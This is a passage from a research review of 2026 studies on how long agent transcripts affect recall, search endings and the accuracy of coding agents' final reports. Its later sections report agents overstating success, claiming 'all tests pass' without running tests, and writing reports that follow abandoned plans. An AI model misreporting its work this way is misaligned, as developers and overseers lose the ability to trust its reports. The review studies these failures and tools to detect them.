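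On the full histories, Codex gathered evidence and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered from it. Accuracy was 69.9% with 100 transcripts and 68.7% with about 500. A RAG system with the same answering model fell from 51.0% to 45.9%. Codex took about three minutes per question and the RAG system less than a second. A three-minute search would be too slow for an agent that answers many small questions during a run, but it may be acceptable before a final report on an hour's work.

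Most of these questions are about how a website works rather than what the agent did there. Recalling which fields an order form has is different from recalling whether the agent submitted the order. Searching the record should help with both, if the agent searches it.

### Finding the decisive mistake

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the decisive error in a failed run, which is the earliest step at which a correct action could still have turned the failure into success. In one such run, a customer asked an airline's agent to change a booking. The airline's rules, given at the start of the transcript, required the same cabin class on every flight in a booking. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only one of the two flights. Attempts to pay for the change then failed, and the agent passed the customer to a human.

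A model that reads only the end of this transcript might blame the payment. To find the real error, it has to connect step 25 with a rule from the start. Existing methods, including seven models given the transcript directly, named the right step in 35% to 50% of cases on short transcripts, but all fell below 15% on the longest ones. Qi and colleagues' method, which keeps recent steps in detail and shortens more distant ones, stayed above 20%.

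Context rot could explain only part of the decline. Longer transcripts contain more wrong steps to choose from, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time in a run of nine steps but less than 1% in a run of 120. Longer runs also contain more errors. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of them decisive, and the agents later repaired most of the others. The models that were given transcripts directly also did not receive all of the text, because the researchers cut off whatever exceeded a limit.

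People found the long runs difficult too. Qi and colleagues had three annotators look for the decisive error in each of 110 failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks. In 24 runs, no two annotators chose the same step, and the researchers dropped those runs. On the remaining 86, which average 120 steps, the best of the seven models found the decisive error 17% of the time.

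The annotations also record what each decisive error contradicted. It was something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool result, in 46% of the failed customer-service runs and 24% of the programming runs. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents had lost track of the earlier information. Annotators placed most decisive errors in the agent's reasoning, where a model can draw a wrong conclusion from a fact it has just used. Pairs of annotators agreed on the type of contradiction only 69% of the time in the customer-service runs and 52% in the programming runs.

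### Readers and agents

In most of these recall tests, the model answering the questions did not carry out the run, and in AgentLongBench no model did. This matters less than it would for people, because an agent can also access its earlier turns only by rereading them. But the agent may have reasoning from those turns that the recorded transcript leaves out, and it can rerun a test during the run, which the model answering the questions cannot do.

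The direct question matters more, because an agent usually gets no such cue when it writes its final report and may do worse than the scores suggest. But a final report rarely has to include an exact count of actions, so an agent that would fail the counting questions could still report accurately what it changed and which tests fail. The error could go in either direction, so the accuracy scores can't be used to estimate how often agents write false reports.

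A model reading a recorded transcript also gains nothing from a flattering answer, so it has little reason to claim that somebody else's failed tests passed. This makes recall tests better at measuring recall, but they can't show whether an agent overclaims to make its own work look good, which is one of the main rival explanations. The direction of the errors could help distinguish that from forgetting. A model that only loses facts should forget tests that passed as well as tests that failed, unless it fills the gaps by assuming success. Accuracy scores hide this difference because they count a forgotten pass and a forgotten failure as the same mistake.

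## Experiments on agents during long tasks

Anything an agent overlooks during a task may affect its next step, and the agent also decides when to stop. Experiments on working agents therefore measure whether the agent solves the task and how it ends the run, rather than how many questions it answers about a finished transcript.

Experiments on agents during long tasks resemble the 150-turn coding run more closely than any recall test does. They also make the effect of context length harder to interpret, because the experimenter doesn't choose how long the context gets.

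### How long searches end

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that try to answer hard questions by searching for and reading documents for up to 100 turns. The researchers tested four open-weight models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5. The context window holds 256,000 tokens in Qwen3.5 and about 200,000 in the others. The researchers needed to read the models' reasoning, so they left out models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose makers usually encrypt it.

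The questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch require searching the web, and BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. Another model sorted each run into one of four endings by reading the submitted answer and the last reasoning before it:

- **Gave up.** The agent said it could not solve the problem and offered no clear answer.
- **Uncertain answer.** The agent gave a clear answer, but its reasoning said that some condition in the question was still unresolved.
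- **Confident answer.** The agent gave a clear answer, and its reasoning treated every condition as met.
- **No answer.** The run reached the turn limit or filled the context window.

On 300 runs that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 98.7% of the time. These are the results on the two web benchmarks, where no run ended without an answer:

| Model and benchmark | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
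|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0, BrowseComp | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, BrowseComp | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5, xbench-DeepSearch | 56.2% | 23.4% | 14.0% | 6.4% |
| GLM-4.7, xbench-DeepSearch | 56.0% | 27.0% | 5.4% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.0, xbench-DeepSearch | 59.0% | 26.6% | 10.0% | 4.4% |
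| MiniMax-M2.5, xbench-DeepSearch | 51.4% | 26.4% | 22.2% | 0.0% |

Accuracy dropped sharply as runs got longer. Confident wrong answers were more common in the shorter runs. In the longer ones, the agents mostly gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers, and this started long before the context window was full.

Confident wrong answers were most common early on, and the agents in long runs mostly recognised that they had not found what they were looking for. This counts against context rot as the cause of false reports. If a long context made agents lose facts and fill the gaps with plausible statements, confident wrong answers should become more common as runs grow. The two benchmarks fit the same pattern. Qwen3.5 made 12.5 tool calls per question on xbench-DeepSearch and 21.7 on BrowseComp, but its confident wrong answers were twice as common on xbench-DeepSearch.

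However, the label "uncertain" comes from the agent's reasoning, and a user may see only the answer. One question asked who was governor of a particular state in 2005. The state had to have the lowest population density in its country, share its state bird with another state, and have a border of over 800 km with a neighbour. The agent chose Alaska and noted in its reasoning that Alaska meets only one of the three conditions, but it submitted only the name of Alaska's governor, Frank Murkowski. The expected answer was a governor in India.

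On BrowseComp, a third of Qwen3.5's runs and almost half of MiniMax-M2.5's ended with a wrong answer of this kind. These don't look like recall failures, since the unmet condition appears in the reasoning just before the answer omits it. Agents clearly admitted failure to the user only when they gave up, at rates from 5.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 38.6% for GLM-4.7. None of these percentages measures how often agents make false statements about their own work, because a wrong answer about a governor is a different kind of error.

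### Why long runs fail anyway

An agent stops searching when it finds the answer, so the runs still going at turn 50 are mostly about questions that were hard from the start. Accuracy would therefore fall with run length even if a long context did no harm.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On each turn the agent solves an easy question with probability 0.10 and a hard one with probability 0.01, and it gives up on either with probability 0.02. None of these numbers changes during a run. If $w_i(t)$ is the share of all questions that are of type $i$ and still unsolved at turn $t$, $s_i$ is the chance of solving that type and $q$ is the chance of giving up, then among the runs that end at turn $t$,

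$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(t)\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i(t)\,(s_i + q)}.$$

This gives 73% for runs that end on the first turn and 35% for runs that end on the fiftieth. The agent is just as capable at turn 50 as at turn 1, but by then the runs on almost all the easy questions have already ended.

A long task also offers more chances to make a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to $s$, if it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs an error:

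$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, half of all runs contain a mistake by step 69, and only 22% reach step 150 without one. The formula is pessimistic because real agents repair errors, but it shows that a fixed error rate can make long runs look much worse than short ones.

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence that task difficulty distorts the link between run length and failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. All 19 agents took more steps in failed runs than in successful ones, with increases ranging from 14% to 112%, but they also all took more steps on harder tasks.

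The researchers then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. Unlike in the earlier comparison, successful runs were longer than failed ones, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6. They were longer on 63% of the tasks.

This comparison doesn't show that extra steps help, because it mixes strong and weak agents. The stronger ones tended to read more code before their first edit and to spend more of the run on testing, which makes a run longer. In one task that needed a one-line fix, two agents took almost the same number of actions, 37 and 36, but used them differently. Claude 4 Sonnet made one edit, checked it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 edited the file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

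It would be better to compare many attempts by the same agent at the same task, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one attempt for each pairing of agent and task. Even with many attempts, a link between length and failure would be hard to interpret, because an attempt that goes badly gets longer as a result. If a coding agent spends 60 turns on a bug it can't fix and then reports success, the bug may have caused both the long transcript and the false report.

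Xia and colleagues tried to separate the effects of difficulty from those of length. They ran each model five times on each question and rated the question's difficulty by how often that model solved it. Even on questions that a model solved at least 80% of the time, it often failed by giving up or submitting a wrong answer it was uncertain about, especially on the two BrowseComp benchmarks.

The researchers also had a model label each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it had repeatedly failed or made no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps more often ended inconclusively, the researchers' term for giving up or answering wrongly with doubts. Longer runs also generally ended this way more often than shorter runs with a similar share of struggling steps. Context rot would produce this difference, but it could also arise because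 the longer runs contain more struggling steps in total and are more likely to concern hard questions.

### Shortening the context as a test

An experimenter can avoid these problems by controlling how much context the agent has. If the same model attempts the same questions with its full history and with a shortened one, the questions are equally hard in both conditions. Any difference in results then comes from the shortening, which can change more than the number of tokens.

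Xia and colleagues first left the history unchanged and asked agents, at most twice per run, to continue after they had given up or submitted an uncertain wrong answer. This had almost no effect. On BrowseComp, the share of inconclusive endings fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. The changes on the other benchmarks were even smaller.

Shortening the history did have an effect. The researchers tried seven methods, five of which appear below for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. The confident wrong answers in the shortened conditions are what remains after subtracting the other outcomes from 100%:

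| Context | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong, or gave up | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 11.6% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Tool results kept for the last three turns only | 43.8% | 18.2% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| As above, plus a summary at 32,000 tokens | 48.2% | 18.0% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
| All but the last tool result deleted at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.0% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
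| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

The best result, 54.0%, came from FoldAgent, in which the main agent hands parts of the search to sub-agents. Each sub-agent works in its own context and returns only a summary of its findings. This keeps the main context short but also changes how the work is divided, so fewer tokens may not account for the whole 19-point gain. Deleting old tool results tests the effect of fewer tokens more directly, and it raised accuracy by about 9 points. Sub-agents also raised GLM-5.0's score from 44.6% to 60.0%, while the weaker GLM-4.7 did better with plain summaries.

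The agent made far more tool calls in every condition that shortened its context. Xia and colleagues conclude that these methods work by letting the agent keep searching, and their results with different thresholds support this. As they lowered the threshold for summarising the history from 64,000 to 48,000 to 32,000 tokens, inconclusive endings fell from 20.2% to 7.2% to 2.4%, and tool calls rose from 41.7 to 57.7. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between repeated runs, while the share of runs that hit a limit without answering rose from 16.0% to 38.0%. A shorter context made the agent keep searching, but beyond a certain point the extra searching did little to improve accuracy.

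Together with the failed prompts to continue, this result is good evidence that something in the accumulated history makes these agents stop. It is less clear that they were failing to recall facts. After thirty failed searches, an agent could reasonably conclude that the answer can't be found, and deleting those searches removes its reason to think so. This fits the original, loose sense of "context rot", a complaint about dead ends piling up, better than the narrow sense.

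Running an agent several times can help even without shortening its history. When Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times per question with its full history and took the most common answer, it scored 52.7% on BrowseComp. Excluding runs that ended with the agent doubting its answer or giving up raised the score to 62.3%. The eight runs used several times as many tool calls as a single search, so the result doesn't show that starting afresh is more efficient. The improvement does show that the agent's doubts were informative, so a system that hides them from users withholds useful information.

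Deleting old tool results made this agent more accurate, but it also raised the rate of confident wrong answers from 11.6% to between 18% and 19%. For false reports, this may be the most important column in the table. Longer searches give an agent more chances to find a wrong answer that looks right, and the deleted results may have included evidence against it.

*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared full and shortened histories on tasks where the agent has to act, such as sending payments through simulated apps, doing office work or helping phone customers. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B on three benchmarks. Keeping only the last five steps lowered the success rate in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs. If length were the only problem, such a large cut should have helped.

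It probably hurt because these tasks often depend on old facts. In one task, the agent looked up its coworkers' account details at step 9 and needed those details at step 33 to pay the coworkers. CarryOn, the researchers' own system, instead keeps short notes on what the agent has done and still has to do, and adds the pieces of earlier tool results that seem relevant to the next step. Depending on the benchmark, 31% to 49% of the pieces it selected were at least ten steps old.

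With this selection, the average success rate was 75.7%, compared with 62.4% for the full history. The largest gain was for Claude Sonnet 5 on the simulated apps, from 43.5% to 79.8%. Unlike Xia and colleagues' agents, these made about 10% fewer tool calls than agents with the full history, so more searching can't explain the improvement. Removing the notes lowered Claude's score to 66.1%, so they account for part of the gain, but that score is still well above the 43.5% with the full history.

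This is probably the best evidence here that irrelevant history harms a recent commercial model during a task, but the researchers ran each setting only once. Their token counts also include inputs that models rejected for exceeding the context limit, so some of the full-history failures may have come from overflow rather than context rot. Finally, they measured whether the agent completed the task, and an agent can fail a task but report the failure accurately.

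In the 150-turn coding run, a harness that kept only the last five turns would delete the failed test result from turn 70, as a bad compaction might. To test whether context rot caused the error, we could instead keep that result and delete 100,000 tokens of unrelated output.

### Agents that stop without checking

Unlike Xia and colleagues' agents, which often registered that something was missing, other search agents seem to treat a question as settled when it isn't. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this illusory completion. They collected 215 questions, each with at least three separate conditions, and had a model keep a ledger of every candidate answer. After each step, the model recorded whether the search results supported, refuted or did not settle each condition, and whether the agent's reasoning affirmed, denied or did not address it.

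A final answer counted as underverified if at least one condition lacked support. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate of the existing agents tested, gave underverified answers to 52.1% of the questions. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b did so for 76.3%. Some underverified answers were still correct, and these made up 19.1% of all Tongyi DeepResearch's answers.

The ledger distinguishes four ways in which this happens, and one run can show several:

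- **Bare assertion.** The agent affirms a condition without any evidence for it.
- **Overlooked refutation.** The search results contradict a condition, but the agent does not reject the candidate on that ground.
- **Stagnation.** The agent repeats searches that add nothing, then answers with a condition still unsettled.
- **Premature exit.** The agent answers without ever addressing a condition.

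Overlooked refutation is the failure most like the failed test at turn 70, because the contradicting fact is already in the transcript. The gpt-oss-120b agent had a 10% rate of overlooked refutation, compared with 60% for premature exit and 56% for stagnation. In most of this agent's failures, the needed evidence was missing from the record, so better recall could not have supplied it. Among the agents trained by reinforcement learning, overlooked refutation was worse in those that performed better overall. Longer searches could be part of the reason, but the comparison is between different agents, not between short and long runs.

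The contrast with Xia and colleagues is smaller than it first appears, because Ko and colleagues count an answer as underverified whether or not the agent expressed doubt about it. They would count the agent that named Frank Murkowski while noting two unmet conditions. Their headline rates therefore combine cases where the agent missed that its work was unfinished with cases where it recognized this and answered anyway.

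In another experiment, Ko and colleagues updated the ledger of evidence during the search and added it to the agent's context before each new step. The ledger only summarized search results the agent already had, but the gpt-oss-120b agent's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and its underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%. So the agent had not been keeping track of its own evidence well. Making it search for longer instead reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3% and took about 27 more turns. The ledger had much less effect on Tongyi DeepResearch, whose accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.9%.

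This kind of ledger could help by putting old evidence near the end of the context, which would counter a recall failure, or by reminding the agent which conditions it has not checked. The improvement therefore does not show whether the agents had failed to recall evidence or failed to check every condition.

Newer agents also stop early in situations where context rot is an unlikely cause. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents that shop online while the site steers them toward inferior products. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on the hardest set, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best. It had little context to lose track of by that point. Agents in both successful and failed runs often said that they had searched enough.

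*BABA-Bench* (2026), which has agents handle long patient-advocacy cases, found that 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open. Only 219 reached the 150-action limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash took the fewest steps of the models tested, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. Of the closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. The study attributes most of the unfinished work to agents not finding the route to a solution.

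### Mistakes that stay in the transcript

A transcript contains the agent's own errors as well as its evidence. To find out whether past errors cause new ones, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task with many turns that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

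Almost all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation continued, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Either the growing context or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused that decline. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

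With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because of length alone. It fell further as the researchers inserted more errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because training teaches models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many mistakes the likely continuation is another mistake.

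Even very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, did worse when the history contained errors, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve this problem. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced it, which offers another explanation for why shortening a history can help an agent.

The effect did not appear in this task when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues propose two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may train models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened those turns' influence. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to their previous answers.

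That last detail limits how far the result applies to final reports. A model can avoid its old errors in a sum by recalculating it from the dictionary, but an agent reporting on 150 turns of coding has to rely on the record of what it did. If it reasons at turn 150, it may check its earlier notes against the test output, or it may repeat them.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed in ordinary conversations when they received an instruction all at once and when they received it in pieces over several turns. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, with an average loss of 39%. The loss was about as large for strong models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, as for small ones. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deteriorated in similar ways. In an update in February 2026, the average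 loss had fallen to 33%.

Splitting an instruction might lose some of its meaning, so the researchers also gave models all the pieces together in a single turn. Performance did not drop comparably, which rules out missing information and leaves the back-and-forth as the explanation. A model that answers before it has every piece must guess at the rest, and its guesses stay in the transcript alongside the corrections. Reasoning models wrote replies 33% longer on average, which the researchers identify as a possible cause of these models' trouble.

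If a user adds requirements halfway through a coding task, the agent's final report might still describe the task as the agent first understood it, even though the later message is in the context. The agent would be failing to use available information because of its early guess about the task, rather than because of the number of tokens.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents in much longer runs, of more than 20 million tokens. The agent manages a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is simple, and some models usually made a profit. But every model had runs that failed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops from which it rarely recovered.

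Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. This is evidence against the idea that an agent works well until old text starts dropping out of its window. It is weaker evidence about the role of context rot, which can begin long before the window is full. An agent that seemed to forget an order could have lost the record of it, failed to use a record it still had, or misread a delivery date and based its next decisions on that mistake.

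## What agents' reports get wrong in real coding sessions

Benchmarks usually grade what an agent did, so its final report rarely affects its score. But developers who hand work to a coding agent often rely on that report. Three studies from 2026 examine what these reports get wrong, using session logs that some developers have published.

All three draw on *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions gathered from public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. These developers are early adopters and watch their agents closely. In Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or objected to its output on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification on about 3%.

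### What developers complained about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had exported with another tool. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer visibly objected. A second pass discarded 46% of these because the quoted evidence didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

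In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent misreported its own work. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often reports are wrong. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify item by item that a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing.

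GPT-5.4 also labelled the cause of each episode and gave "context loss" for 4.30% of them. This label covers any output that conflicts with something established earlier in the conversation, whether the agent forgot it or chose not to look back. It could include a rule lost in compaction or one the agent ignored, so 4.30% is not a rate of context rot. The most common label, at 36.49%, was a failure to follow a clear instruction for no identifiable reason, which may include some recall failures. For misreported work, "cannot determine" made up 48.17% of the cause labels.

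The labelling model received only a short description of each episode and a few quotations, not the session. The model that found the episodes read every session, but with long agent turns trimmed to their beginning and end, sometimes to 500 characters in very long sessions. The trimming could easily have removed a test result in the middle of turn 70 that contradicted a report at turn 150. Tang and colleagues repeated the search on 30 untrimmed sessions and found mostly the same episodes, with an overlap of 81.8%. Even the human experts agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

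Misreported work made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, although complaints per user message fell. The growth was not statistically significant within editor sessions or within command-line sessions. Part of it may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, most of which date from late in the period, because misreports make up 26.66% of complaints in those sessions and 20.36% in editor sessions.

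### Claims that agents took back

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 of these misreport labels. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. For 339 claims, the records were good enough to establish what was wrong:

| Category | What was wrong | Claims | Share |
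|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | The agent claimed complete work, but a required part was missing | 110 | 32.4% |
| Overstated success | The promised behaviour failed under a condition it should have covered | 71 | 20.9% |
| Overstated success | The agent took an edit or limited check as proof that a feature worked | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported observation | Wrong outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
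| Misreported observation | Wrong account of an action, such as whether it happened | 13 | 3.8% |
| Misreported observation | Wrong number | 11 | 3.2% |
| Misattributed evidence | Work or a result credited to the wrong feature or service | 13 | 3.8% |
| Misattributed evidence | Work or a result credited to the wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
| Misattributed evidence | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 | 0.9% |
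| Faulty explanation | An unproven cause stated as fact | 25 | 7.4% |
| Faulty explanation | A wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 | 5.0% |

A claim can have more than one type. Overstated success covers 235 distinct claims (69.3%), while only 3.8% of claims misstate the history of actions. The false "all tests pass" from the 150-turn coding run would count as misreporting the outcome of a check, a type that covers 6.2% of claims.

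Many of the overstatements don't require the agent to have forgotten anything. In one case, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent had never tested the plugin in the real program, so perfect recall of the transcript would not have revealed the fault.

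Recall failure could still explain some overstatements, for example if the missing part was a requirement from an early message. It is a more natural suspect when an agent misreports an observation or misattributes evidence, because the transcript is then more likely to contain the contradicting fact. Those two categories make up about a fifth of the claims. Three cases from them show how differently such errors can arise:

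- An agent listed a chart button among seven places where it had added a tooltip. It had imported the tooltip's code into the chart's file but never put the tooltip on the button. The transcript contained the actual edit, so this could be a recall failure in which the agent's intention filled the gap.
- An agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." The remaining line showed that the checker had run on 236 files, not that it had found nothing, and a later check found a formatting error. The agent's own filter would have kept any warning out of its context.
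- After pushing a fix, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result in its transcript named an older version of the code. Here a real result for the wrong version acted as a distractor.

An agent's admission of a mistake doesn't show that it could have recalled the correct fact. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that could be, the agent listed the folder again, found ten files and corrected itself. The new listing put the answer at the end of its context, so the agent didn't need to recall the earlier listing.

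### Checking reports that nobody had challenged

Yang and colleagues also randomly sampled 435 reports, one per session, whether or not the user had objected. One researcher compared each report with the transcript up to that point, and another checked the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

"Unfaithful" is broader than "false report" as used here, because it includes claims that go beyond the evidence in the transcript without contradicting it, and such claims may even be true. A count by the research lab Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found overselling of success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Stricter criteria probably explain most of the difference between the two counts.

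To automate the comparison, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the transcript that came before it, but nothing from after the report, such as a user's complaint. It then works in three steps:

1. It picks out the statements in the report that the transcript can confirm or refute.
2. It compares each statement with the transcript. The error categories guide the comparison, so it checks whether a result belongs to the right version or whether a claim of completion covers everything the user asked for.
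3. It labels each statement faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same report and transcript and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Precision is the share of a method's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims it caught:

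| Method | Precision | Recall | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. These scores imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful.

FaithDetector flagged an agent's false claim that a list had infinite scrolling, when the saved code used a "Load more" button. The baseline missed this. In another case, FaithDetector raised a false alarm because the agent had not confirmed that an installation created a file it normally creates.

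The two methods used the same model and transcripts, so the baseline often overlooked evidence that the model could use when it checked claims more systematically. An agent writing a final report has even less prompting than the baseline, since nobody has asked it to look for errors. This resembles the weaker form of recall failure, in which the model would recall the fact if asked directly. However, Astra came out in September 2026, so other models presumably wrote most of these reports, and researchers would have to question those models to find out whether they could have used the evidence. The researchers who annotated the claims may also have made some of the same mistakes as the detector.

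### Reports that resemble the plan

The agent that claimed a tooltip on the chart button may have described what it had planned instead of what it had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined whether agents generally do this, using an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions. They converted the agent's stated plan $P$, the log of its tool calls $L$ and its final message $R$ into sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and executing, so that they could compare the three.

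They first measured omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 90.6%, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. They also gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. Its reconstructions had an average F1 score of 0.202.

The omission figure is high mostly because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, each of which could match only one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions must omit at least 93% of them. The final message may also cover only the user's last request, while the log covers the whole session. Leaving out most actions doesn't make a report false, but the user learns about a failed test only if the agent chooses it as one of the few things to mention.

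The second measure is divergence, the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

$$\text{Div} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of planned steps, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with or without other steps in between. A third measure, the repair index, compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

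$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P) - \text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 0.33. If the agent reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both claims match the plan, but the log supports only the first, so the repair index is 0.5.

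Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548). Reports fitted the log better when agents kept to their plans, but fitted the plan better when agents abandoned them. In a regression, the index was 0.771 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when agents did not follow the plan at all than when they followed it completely.

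Part of this link is built into the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, every step the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the repair index can't be above zero. More generally,

$$\text{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\text{Div}.$$

Higher divergence therefore leaves more room for a positive index, even if the agent ignores its plan when it writes the report. The estimate barely changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that control doesn't remove the built-in link between divergence and the index. Pairing each session's plan and log with a report from a different session would be one way to measure the link. These sequences do show drift, but its size is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

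### The validation step that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also wanted to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command to the log, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the claims the rules could not match, which were more than half. They then judged 99 of the claims given to the model by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

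The model and the human judgements agreed on only 56% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model rated 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the human judgements, so it was much too lenient toward the agents. By the model's count, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, but the researchers drew no conclusion from that number. The model did pass the check on extracting plans from the agents' messages, with an F1 score of 0.814, and the drift result depends on that step.

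One of the claims judged by hand was much like the false report in the coding run. An agent said all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files. The agent could not have overlooked a failed result, because it had never run a test.

### Why confabulation would follow the plan

A model that confabulates a report can take plausible text from its plan. The plan is already in the transcript, often in full sentences such as "then I'll run the tests", which an agent can turn into a report by changing the tense. The plan may also appear several times, for example in a to-do list that the agent updates as it works, while the evidence of what happened may be one line of machine output. The results on repeated facts and on questions that share no words with the answer both suggest that a model would find the plan more easily than that line.

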